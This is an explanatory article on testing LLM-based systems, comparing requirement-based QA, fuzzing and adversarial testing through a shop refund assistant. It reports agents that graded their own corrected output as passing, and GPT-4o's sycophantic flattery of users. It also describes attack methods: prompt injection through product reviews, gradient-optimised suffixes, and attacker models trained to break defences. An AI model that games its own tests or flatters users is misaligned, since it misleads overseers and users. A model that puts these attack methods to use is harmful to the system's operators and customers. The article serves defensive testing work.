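# Fuzzing, adversarial testing and conventional quality assurance for AI systems

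## Three kinds of testing and what a generative model changes

Software testing looks for defects in a program and assesses its quality, usually by running the program on chosen inputs and examining the output. Conventional quality assurance checks a system against stated requirements. Fuzzing runs a program on inputs generated in bulk to find failures that nobody listed. It dates back to a class project that Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. Adversarial testing looks for the worst input that an opponent could find. All three are older than today's generative models, which use machine learning to produce text, images or code on request, and developers now apply them to products built on such models. Each method checks for different things, so a clean result from one cannot replace a result from another.

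### The vocabulary, on a ten-line program

Suppose a shop refunds the full price of an unopened item within 30 days, 80 percent if the customer has opened the box, and nothing after that. A short function computes the amount:

```
def refund(price, days, opened):
    if price < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative price")
    if days > 30:
        return 0
    if opened:
        amount = price * 0.8
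    else:
        amount = price
    return round(amount, 2)
```

One test of this function might use a price of 40 euros, 10 days since purchase and an opened box, with 32 euros as the expected result. SEBoK's *Test Cases (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, follows a 2004 IEEE standard in defining a test case as a set of inputs, execution conditions and expected results developed for a particular objective. An expected result is only one way to tell success from failure, so a slightly wider definition is more useful: an input, the conditions under which the program runs, and the rule for deciding whether the result passes or fails.

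The oracle is whatever determines whether an output is a failure. For the refund function, it could be the expected figure of 32 euros, a crash, a general rule (no refund exceeds the price) or a person who reads the result.

The search strategy is the rule for choosing the next input. A tester working from the shop's policy would try one input for each clause, plus the values on either side of the 30-day limit. A fuzzer would produce thousands of combinations, many of them malformed. Someone playing a dishonest customer would first work out which of the three values the customer controls, and then which setting would benefit the customer most.

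Coverage measures how much of something a set of tests has exercised. Four test cases (a negative price, a return after 31 days, an opened box and an unopened one) execute every line of the function but still miss a defect. If a wrong purchase date makes the number of days −5, the function refunds an item that the customer has not yet bought. A fuzzer that counted only crashes would also miss this, although it would soon find a different failure, because the function stops with an error when it receives the word "ten" in place of a number. Catching the negative number of days requires a better oracle, such as a rule against refunds on future purchases.

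*CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the introductory syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), lists as its first principle that testing can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none.

### A shop assistant, and the model inside it

Suppose the shop now adds a customer-service assistant to its website. The assistant is built from common components: a language model, an order lookup, and a refund tool limited to 50 euros. It handles 20,000 conversations a day. The shop requires it to state the refund policy correctly, never refund more than 50 euros without human approval, and never reveal another customer's data.

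Most of such a system lies outside the model. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides these applications into three layers. The outer shell is conventional code, which in this case receives messages, fetches orders and pays refunds. The middle layer assembles the prompt, the text that the model reads, from the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the order record. The core is the model with its settings and built-in safety mechanisms. From the shell to the core, behaviour becomes less predictable and testing costs more. Unit tests of single functions and integration tests of connected parts work in the shell much as they always have.

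A fault in one layer can also cause errors in another. If the order lookup returns a price in cents and the prompt presents it as euros, the model will describe a 45-euro kettle as costing 4,500 euros. Testing the model alone would not reveal the cause.

The distinction between the model and the system determines what counts as a failure. Suppose a customer talks the model into requesting a refund of 500 euros, and the refund tool's code rejects the request. The model has misbehaved, but the system has met its requirement. The privacy requirement may be less well protected. If the lookup accepts any order number from anyone, only the model's behaviour keeps one customer from reading another's address. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if the right controls surround them, and that components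 that are each safe can still combine into a vulnerable system.

### What changes when a model produces the output

A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, samples a piece according to them, and repeats. The assistant may therefore answer the same message by quoting the refund policy correctly one time and wrongly the next. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe correctness in agents (models that work through tools over several steps) as often "distributional rather than point-valued". They compare the effect with flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Ordinary programs can also vary when they run tasks in parallel or depend on outside services. Engineers can usually control that variation, as Ma and colleagues note, whereas sampling is part of a language model's normal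 operation.

A tester therefore learns little about an input from one passing run, and more from how often the input fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a single sampled output shows a given behaviour. The researchers found that this probability was small but not zero for many queries. Some requests that a model refused on most attempts still produced useful harmful instructions when they sampled often enough.

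The second change is that no one can write a complete specification. For prices up to 1,000 euros and up to 365 days, the refund function has about 73 million valid inputs, so a computer could try them all. For a generative model, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ possible twenty-word prompts. Most are nonsense, but no one can list all the sensible ones or every acceptable reply to each. Huo and colleagues add that acceptability can depend on phrasing, context and the role of the person asking.

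Conventional software also has incomplete specifications. The literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) points out that everyday software rarely has a written specification at all. Even the shop's 50-euro rule leaves open whether two payments of 40 euros on one order break the limit together, since each stays under it. Someone could close every gap of this kind for the refund function in an afternoon, but no amount of writing would be enough to do the same for free conversation.

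Inputs also carry meaning, which complicates any method that relies on small edits. "I have not opened the box" and "I have now opened the box" differ by one letter but call for different refunds. Research on attacks against image classifiers could often ignore this problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that such work typically assumed that a small enough change to an input leaves the correct answer unchanged. With text, a tester who alters an input has to check whether the correct answer has changed too. Conversely, "sort a list" and "arrange list elements in order" share little wording but mean the same thing. Ma and colleagues suggest using such equivalents to test stability, by giving a code-writing model 100 rewordings of one task and expecting working code in at least 95 percent of cases.

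Finally, generative systems rarely fail by crashing. An assistant that invents a 60-day return period produces a fluent sentence, and the servers log a successful request. Huo and colleagues warn that an agent can fail silently, when the consequences of an early misunderstanding appear only many steps later; agents that repair software often take more than 40 steps. This affects fuzzing most, because its classic oracle is the crash, which takes almost no effort to check. Testers of generative systems have to supply a rule, a human reader or a second model to grade the output.

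### The three goals, stated exactly

All three goals can be written in terms of the elicitation probability. Let $x$ be an input, which for the assistant means everything the customer writes in one conversation, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that the system's response to $x$ contains a chosen bad outcome. The refund function always gives the same result for the same values, so its $p(x)$ is either 0 or 1, while the assistant's can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

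In quality assurance, testers check whether the output is acceptable for each input on a list $x_1, \ldots, x_k$. When the same input can produce different outputs, they check whether each failure probability $p(x_i)$ is at or below a tolerated rate. Someone at the shop has to choose that rate. They may accept one wrong policy statement in a thousand, but the privacy requirement contains the word "never", so its tolerated rate is zero.

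Fuzzing asks whether a large generated stream contains any failure at all. If the stream holds $N$ inputs and the system answers each once, independently, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr).$$

Jones and colleagues use the same expression for the queries that a deployed model receives, and call it the aggregate risk. Fuzzing, however, as Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) define it in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, runs a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond what the program expects. The failure rate on those inputs therefore doesn't estimate the failure rate among customers.

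Adversarial testing asks for a maximum:

$$\max_{x \in A} \; p(x),$$

where $A$ is the set of inputs that the opponent may send. To fix that set, and the bad outcome itself, the tester needs a threat model. Carlini and colleagues describe one as a set of assumptions about the opponent's goals, knowledge and capabilities; for a system that anyone can query repeatedly, it should also state how many attempts the opponent can afford. Testers can seldom compute the maximum. They can only search, and the best attack they find shows that the true value is at least that high.

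Some invented figures show how much the three kinds of testing can differ in what they catch. Suppose the assistant reveals another customer's data in one conversation out of 100,000. A set of 500 test conversations drawn from ordinary traffic has about a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the problem, while a single day of real traffic has an 18 percent chance of triggering it. Suppose also that every leak comes from one odd phrasing, which one customer in 50,000 uses and which works half the time. The average is still one in 100,000, but an opponent who learns the phrasing succeeds about half the time. In a more extreme example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion runs, and a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching the failure.

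Adversarial testing does not replace the other two kinds of test. For example, a shop's assistant might answer a routine question wrongly by telling every customer that the return period is 14 days when it is 30. A tester imitating a thief who wants refunds may never notice this error, because the thief has no reason to ask about the return period.

### Loose words, and the dispute over "red teaming"

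People use all these names loosely. ISTQB separates testing, which examines the product, from quality assurance, which improves the process that makes it, but acknowledges that many people use the terms interchangeably. Using "conventional quality assurance" to mean checking stated requirements follows this looser usage. The meaning of "fuzzing" has also broadened. When Manès and colleagues could not decide whether a publication belonged in their survey, they included it if it contained the word "fuzz".

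"Red teaming" has the least settled meaning of these terms. The colour comes from the Prussian army's war games, which Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace to 1812. They regard red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that should question a project's assumptions before anyone builds it. They liken it to acceptance testing, the check that a finished product does what its buyers need, and call fuzzing a narrower technical approach. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, instead use one label for red teaming, adversarial testing and jailbreaking (getting a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) gives the main aim as a complete view of everything harmful that a system might do, rather than a search for a maximum. Practitioners disagree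 as well. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described their work as simulating an adversary, while a risk manager described testing in advance to prevent harmful output.

The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, later reported that some experts consider this sort of prompting closer to boundary or stress testing of software than to red teaming in security, where a team emulates a real attack on a network or building. The comparison to software testing fits DEF CON tasks such as getting a model to give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, which requires no opponent, better than it fits extracting a planted credit card number, which a thief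 would attempt.

Sinha and colleagues want to close the gap by treating AI red teaming as a branch of the older practice of red teaming in cybersecurity. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or analysing it for vulnerabilities. The two groups therefore work separately, though this doesn't settle whether they should merge. Opponents of a merger argue that AI systems differ in kind from other software and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young field. This objection has some merit, since many known weaknesses of models have no patch, whereas a small code change often repairs an ordinary vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route and ignore the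 boundary between AI and other software. Someone who wants another customer's address from the shop assistant can try to persuade the model, or can enter a different order number and see whether the lookup accepts it.

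## Conventional quality assurance: checking stated requirements

A requirement such as "state the refund policy correctly" is too general to run as a test, so conventional quality assurance turns it into a list of specific inputs, each of which the system passes or fails. The tester divides the possible inputs into classes that the system should treat alike, then writes test cases using a value from inside each class and several at its edges. The team decides which results count as a pass, runs the cases, and saves them to run again after every change.

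### From a requirement to test cases

For the shop's refund function, the number of days since purchase falls into three classes: below 0, from 0 to 30, and above 30. If the function handles day 12 correctly, it should also handle day 17 correctly, because both values follow the same path through the code. One test per class is therefore enough unless a programmer has misplaced a limit. Programmers sometimes write `days >= 30` where the policy requires `days > 30`, and that version gives correct answers on days 12 and 45 but a wrong one on day 30. Testers therefore add the boundary values, here −1, 0, 30 and 31.

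A boundary can move when another input changes. The refund tool has a limit of 50 euros. An unopened item reaches that limit at a price of 50 euros, but an opened item, which is refunded at 80 percent, reaches it at 62.50 euros. A tester who tries opened items priced at 50 and 50.01 euros gets refunds of 40 and 40.01 euros and never tests the limit.

The same technique works for most of the parts around a model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends unit tests for every component that behaves deterministically, such as tools, memory and knowledge bases. Some of its sample tests send a knowledge base empty strings, long strings and special characters, and others check whether one user can read another user's memory. A similar check would suit the shop's order lookup, to test whether one customer can see another customer's orders.

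Input classes are less reliable for the model itself. No code guarantees that the assistant will treat questions about day 12 and day 17 the same way, so each class is only the tester's guess about how the model behaves. Testing several members of each class, in several wordings, makes it safer to rely on that guess.

### Choosing combinations

Inputs also combine. Suppose the shop's testers pick five factors that might affect the assistant's answer and give each of them four values:

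| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days since purchase | 1 | 30 | 31 | 365 |
| Price in euros | 10 | 50 | 51 | 500 |
| Condition of the item | unopened | opened | faulty | not mentioned |
| Request | explain the policy | pay a refund | exchange the item | cancel a return |
| Language | English | German | Polish | Turkish |

Five factors with four values each allow $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Pairwise testing only needs to cover every pair of values from different factors. There are ten ways to choose two of the five factors, and each choice gives 16 pairs of values, which makes 160 pairs. Sixteen tests can cover them all, and this is the minimum because days and price alone form 16 pairs and each test contains only one of those.

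The next table shows one such set. Each cell is a test, and its three digits give the condition, the request and the language, in that order. For example, the cell for 31 days and 50 euros contains 431, which means that a customer who doesn't mention the item's condition asks in English to exchange it.

| Days | €10 | €50 | €51 | €500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
| 30 | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
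| 31 | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| 365 | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

Each test contains ten pairs, so the 16 tests contain exactly 160 pairs, with no repeats. Writing the table also shows that the requirements are missing a rule for faulty items in the shop's policy, so nobody can yet write the expected results for the four tests that include one.

Pairwise testing assumes that one value or a pair of values is enough to trigger a failure. If a failure needs three particular values, the set will probably miss it, because the five factors form 640 triples and the 16 tests contain only a quarter of them. For example, the assistant might misstate the policy only to Turkish-speaking customers who ask about opened items on day 31. The only test in the table with an opened item on day 31 is in Polish, so the set would miss this failure.

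The method works less well on free text. On a web form with five drop-down menus, the five factors would be the whole input. In a conversation, the tester has invented those factors, and a customer's message also varies in length, tone, spelling and the order of the facts. Each value also covers many different messages, since there are countless ways to ask for an exchange in English. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a slight change to a prompt's wording or order noticeably changed the behaviour of the same model version. Running each test only once can also miss a failure that occurs only some of the time. The 16 tests are still a good way to spread a small budget over the known factors, but they no longer guarantee that the tester will find every faulty pair.

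### CheckList and its three types of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this style of testing to language models with a method called CheckList. The models did narrow tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are three types of test.

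A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, modelled on the unit test. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a place name, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the output in a known way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message about an airline should not make the model rate the message as more positive. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted the second and third types from metamorphic testing of software. Both compare the outputs before and after a change, so the tester doesn't need a correct answer for either. Templates with blanks for a negation, a verb and an object let the tester produce many cases at once.

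The results showed that a model with high overall accuracy can still fail most cases of a particular kind. A version of the BERT model scored 92.7 percent on a standard sentiment test set, yet failed 84.8 percent of cases such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed between 90 and 100 percent of these cases. The failure rates come from template sentences aimed at known weaknesses, so they don't estimate how often ordinary users saw errors. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. The models tested are long out of date, but the three types of test still apply.

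For the shop assistant, a minimum functionality test could ask whether a customer can return an unopened kettle after 40 days. An invariance test would change the customer's name and expect the same answer. A directional test would change 40 days to 20 and expect the answer to change from no to yes. A program can compare the labels a sentiment model returns, but the assistant answers in sentences, so someone has to decide which sentences count as "no".

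### Repeated runs and a required pass rate

Because the assistant samples its replies, the tester runs each case several times and sets a minimum number of passes. Suppose the shop considers a 95 percent pass rate acceptable and an 80 percent pass rate unacceptable. If the tester runs each case 20 times and requires at least 19 passes, he or she will reject a case with the 95 percent rate about 26 percent of the time and accept one with the 80 percent rate about 7 percent of the time. Requiring at least 90 passes in 100 runs reduces both error rates to around 1 percent, but the 16 pairwise tests then take 1,600 conversations after every change.

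*AgentAssay* (2026) presents a tool that reduces the number of runs by using a sequential test, which checks the evidence as results come in and stops when the evidence is strong enough for a verdict. For example, if a case fails five of its first six runs, the tool can stop there instead of completing all 100.

The shop also needs a separate threshold for each requirement. If 368 of 400 cases pass, the score is 92 percent whether the 32 failures are clumsy greetings or leaks of other customers' addresses. One leaked address should block a release, and even a test run with no leaks doesn't prove that the system will never leak one.

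Huo and colleagues note that general-purpose test frameworks such as PyTest have no built-in way to state a requirement about repeated runs or about the sequence of steps an agent takes. They call for "distributional assertions", which would pass or fail a set of runs as a whole, and for replaying recorded runs closely enough to use them as regression tests.

The system being tested must also not grade its own work. *AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that corrected their own errors during a test and then graded the corrected output as a pass. Its framework uses separate components to carry out the task and grade it, and records every fix. In tests of real skills (packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task), some apparent pass rates of 100 percent had hidden repeatable failures on the first attempt.

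### Regression testing when the model can change

In ordinary software, teams run regression tests after changing the code. For the assistant, they should also run them after a change to the prompt, a tool description, the sampling settings or the model. A supplier may change the model without warning. Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented smart-home agent. A user says "It's too dark to read", and the agent turns on the lights. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes asks whether the user would like the reading lamp on instead. A test that expects one exact string is unsuitable here because both responses are reasonable. The team has to decide which behaviour it requires and test for that. It should also run the tests on a schedule, since a supplier's update won't appear in the team's own record of changes.

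Suppose the shop rewrites its prompt, and the new version passes 92 percent of 400 cases where the old one passed 90 percent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent cases as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

That is 1.36 percentage points for the new version and 1.5 for the old one. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

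$$\sqrt{1.36^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.02 \text{ points}.$$

The two-point improvement is therefore about one standard error. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +6 points, so the new prompt may be better, worse or the same. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 3,200 cases for each version, according to Miller's sample-size formula.

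If both versions answered the same 400 cases, the tester can learn more by comparing the results case by case. Suppose the new prompt repairs eight failures and breaks nothing. The standard error of the difference is then 0.7 points, and the improvement is almost three standard errors. If it repairs 20 failures and breaks 12, the totals are the same, but the standard error is 1.4 points and the evidence is weak. Some of the 12 broken cases may have changed by chance, and rerunning each one several times would show which really got worse.

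Pairing works best with repeated runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of uncertainty: the model may answer the same question differently, and another equally good set of questions might have been easier or harder. Across more than 100,000 model comparisons, the first source was usually larger once the comparison was paired. Averaging several answers per question reduces that source. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models scoring near 50 percent needs a difference of 11 points to reach the usual level of significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging to between 2 and 4.

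Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into sampling, to get stable results, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. At temperature zero, the model always gets a true-or-false question right if it used to do so 51 percent of the time, and always gets it wrong if the figure was 49 percent. This makes the answers stable but increases the differences between questions. In his example, the part of the variance that repeated runs cannot remove triples. The shop also needs results for the setting its customers will use.

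A suite can also have fewer independent observations than cases. Suppose the shop's 400 cases are 40 questions, each worded ten ways. If all the wordings of a question pass or fail together, the suite contains 40 independent observations, and at a 90 percent pass rate the standard error is 4.7 points instead of 1.5. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the estimate that treated the questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small.

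Trying many prompts also makes false alarms more likely. Six versions allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 54 percent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore analyses all the versions in a single statistical model. A small team can avoid much of the problem by choosing one candidate first and then testing it against the current version on fresh cases.

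### How a public benchmark differs

A public benchmark is also a fixed list of inputs with a score, but its users want to know how well a model would do on similar tasks, so they treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. Miller's error bars depend on this assumption. In a requirement-based suite, the tester picks cases on purpose, including boundary values that few customers will ever send, so the pass rate doesn't estimate the pass rate on customers' inputs, however small its error bar.

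Wang mentions an exception, a driving theory test with published questions. If only those questions matter, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, and only the variation in the answers remains. The same is often true of a regression suite. For example, the shop may want to know only whether the new prompt broke the privacy case.

Hasan and colleagues similarly distinguish evaluation, which measures how an agent behaves and performs, from testing, which checks that a system meets its requirements and still meets them as the code changes. They warn that an agent can rank highly on a benchmark and still get stuck in loops or fail when a tool fails. A benchmark can help the shop choose between two models, but no public benchmark includes the shop's 30-day rule or 50-euro limit.

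### What developers test

Recent studies of open-source agents suggest that developers test the code around the model much more than the model's behaviour. Hasan and colleagues examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70 percent of the testing effort went into deterministic parts such as tools and workflows, and less than 5 percent into the part where the model plans. Prompts appeared in about 1 percent of tests. Tools for grading variable output were similarly rare. Developers more often adapted familiar checks, such as testing whether a reply contains a required item instead of comparing the whole text.

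*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 agent projects with at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 87.3 percent had conventional tests and 49.7 percent had some form of evaluation, benchmark or red-team-like test. Only eight projects, or 5.1 percent, had tests for prompt injection (text in a web page or e-mail that a model follows as an instruction), jailbreaks or similar attacks. These figures do not measure the quality of the tests.

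Much of this balance makes sense because deterministic parts are easy to test and, as Dai and colleagues point out, many agent failures begin as ordinary software bugs, such as a misread argument. Neglecting prompts is harder to defend, since editing one sentence can change every reply.

The code that handles the model's output is also poorly tested. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that the developers' own tests in ten widely used agent systems ran an average of 44 percent of the lines in this code, ranging from 5 to 93 percent. When the researchers planted small faults in the code, the tests caught about a third of them. In the shop, this is the code that reads the model's request for a refund and passes the amount to the payment tool. A tester can check it without calling the model, by supplying a request for "45,00" euros and seeing whether the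 code pays 45 or 4,500, so the model's randomness can't fully explain the poor testing. Xiong and colleagues attribute part of it to the work of setting up a realistic test, with the right data and program state. They built a tool to generate such tests and found 122 bugs, 69 of which the developers had confirmed when the researchers submitted the paper.

All three studies cover open-source projects, and companies may run larger private suites. Two public reports give some idea of how those can fail.

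### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then relied on. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt within days and began withdrawing the update on April 28. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

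OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before the release. Automated evaluations measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations tested mostly for direct harm by malicious users. In-house experts talked to the model, and a small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some of the experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

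The Model Spec, OpenAI's written requirements for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy explicitly, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related behaviour, but their work was not yet part of that process. The problem was a missing test case rather than a failure of the method. Checking that every written requirement had at least one test, the most basic form of requirement coverage, would have exposed the gap.

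OpenAI believes that the update became more sycophantic partly because its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied on users' approval, so it was unlikely to catch this fault, and adding more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. A sycophancy test would not have been easy to write either, since someone must decide where warmth ends and flattery begins. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when the metrics are good.

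### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that ran its Claude models, which made some responses worse between August and early September 2025. Users complained, but the company's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial deployments to small groups had not shown the problem. Anthropic wrote that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which helped to hide the problem. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

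The first bug began on August 5 and sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine change sent more traffic to the wrong servers and the share rose to 16 percent in the worst hour. The early stage would have been hard to detect from a general quality score. If a model normally passes 90 percent of a 1,000-request test suite, about eight requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and even if all eight had failed, the score would have fallen by less than one standard error. A conventional integration test of the routing code could have checked directly that short requests reached the right servers. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

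The second bug came from a faulty server configuration on August 25. It occasionally made the models produce out-of-place characters, such as Thai or Chinese text in an answer to an English question. A short rule can detect this symptom, and Anthropic has since added such a check to its deployment process. The gap here was clearly a missing test, although even with one, catching a rare symptom requires sampling many replies.

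The third bug is a harder case for the method. In December 2024, engineers found that their code sometimes dropped the most probable next piece of text when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in an operation that quickly picks out the most probable candidates. That operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

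Removing a workaround should trigger a regression run. A stored test for the December symptom might still have passed, because the new failures depended on conditions that the old test might not have included, such as which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on. A better test would have compared the fast operation with an exact calculation across many batch sizes and configurations. Engineers could have written it as an ordinary unit test, but only if they had already suspected that operation.

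## Adversarial testing: looking for the worst input an opponent could find

In adversarial testing, someone deliberately tries to make the system fail, whereas test cases drawn from requirements cover only faults that someone has already thought of. Adversarial testing produces examples of inputs that make the system misbehave, usually messages or documents, and some measure of how hard they were to find.

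### Threat models for the shop assistant

The search needs a threat model first, because different opponents may be able to send different inputs. Suppose the shop's assistant also reads product reviews to answer questions about kettles. A dishonest customer can attack it through the chat, while a stranger can post a review that contains instructions for it (a prompt injection).

| | Dishonest customer | Review writer |
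|---|---|---|
| Wants | refunds for items never returned | other customers' addresses |
| Can change | every message in a conversation | the text of one review |
| Sees | the assistant's replies | nothing, except by posing as a customer |
| Can afford | attempts until the shop closes the account | one attempt each time the assistant reads the review |

The customer wants the input with the highest failure probability, $\max_{x \in A} p(x)$, where $A$ contains every conversation that the chat window accepts. The review writer controls only part of what the model reads. Let $u$ be another customer's question and $a$ the text of the review. The writer doesn't know which question will come, so the best review is the one that succeeds most often on average:

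$$\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_u\,[\,p(u, a)\,].$$

Researchers often test an easier task, in which the attacker sees each conversation first and writes a separate text for it. The attacker's average success rate is then $\mathbb{E}_u[\max_{a} p(u, a)]$. This is at least as high as the rate for any single text used in every conversation, because the attacker can still use that text whenever nothing works better. The test therefore shows what an attacker who sees the conversation could do, and an equally skilled and patient attacker who doesn't see it would do no better.

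Testers also have to decide how much the opponent knows about the defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) follows a rule from cryptography that dates to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, and assumes that the opponent knows the design and has plenty of computing power. It distinguishes three levels of access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute anything from them. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and sees either the model's output probabilities or just its replies. The shop's customers see only replies. But if the shop uses a model with published parameters, an opponent can download a copy, use white-box access to search for inputs that make it fail, and then try them on the shop's system.

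### From pixels to sentences

Many of these methods come from research on image classifiers, where the allowed set had a simple definition. Take an image $x^{(0)}$ whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, and let the attacker change each value by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$A = \{\, x : \max_i |x_i - x_i^{(0)}| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 8$, a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, which most people would not notice. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the set can contain up to $17^{150{,}528}$ images. That is too many to try, so the search uses the gradient of the classifier's error, which shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would make the classifier more wrong. The search moves every value a small step in that direction, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats. This method, projected gradient descent, takes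 little computation, and Nasr and colleagues write that such algorithms broke image defences far more effectively than any human could. Even though researchers had a clear definition and a strong search method, conferences kept publishing defences that variants of known attacks later broke.

Text has no agreed equivalent of $\varepsilon$. Counting changed letters doesn't work, since turning "not" into "now" can reverse the meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A second model could estimate how close two sentences are in meaning, but it would also make mistakes. More importantly, an opponent in a chat has no original message to stay close to. The dishonest customer can send a poem, a forged policy document or twenty pages of Turkish. The limits that matter are practical, such as which text the opponent can write, how long it can be and how many attempts the shop allows.

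### What a search learns from each attempt

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks on language models as the same loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them, keeps the most promising and uses those to propose better ones. Fuzzers that learn from feedback work in a similar way. The main difference between attacks is how much the attacker learns from a failed attempt.

An attacker who has a language model's parameters can use gradients, but they help less with text than with images. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced. The attacker can use the gradient to estimate which replacements might help, but then has to run the model to check them. One well-known method optimises a 20-token suffix in 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient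 attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that edit the text directly.

An attacker without access to the target model's parameters can use a second model to rewrite earlier attempts. This search needs a graded score, because if the attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, almost all early attempts look equally bad and the search becomes random guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a critic model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and gave the rewriting model both the rating and the target's reply. When a defence included a detector that reported its confidence, they gave the rewriting model that confidence score too.

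The attacker can also train the attacking model. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the model had five tries at a task in each session and received the target's reply and a score after each try. It went through 32 sessions per task, and the training reinforced whatever had scored well. Against one defence, the model made almost no progress at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of how the defence worked.

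Human experts don't need a score. They can read a refusal, guess why the model refused, and try something unrelated to their earlier attempts. But they are slow and expensive, and their skill varies widely.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

A saved list of attacks is useful as a regression suite because it shows whether old weaknesses have returned. Developers often also use such a list to claim that a defence works, but some train the defence on examples much like those on the list, so a low attack success rate may only show that the defence recognises them. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with almost perfect results on public lists were often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

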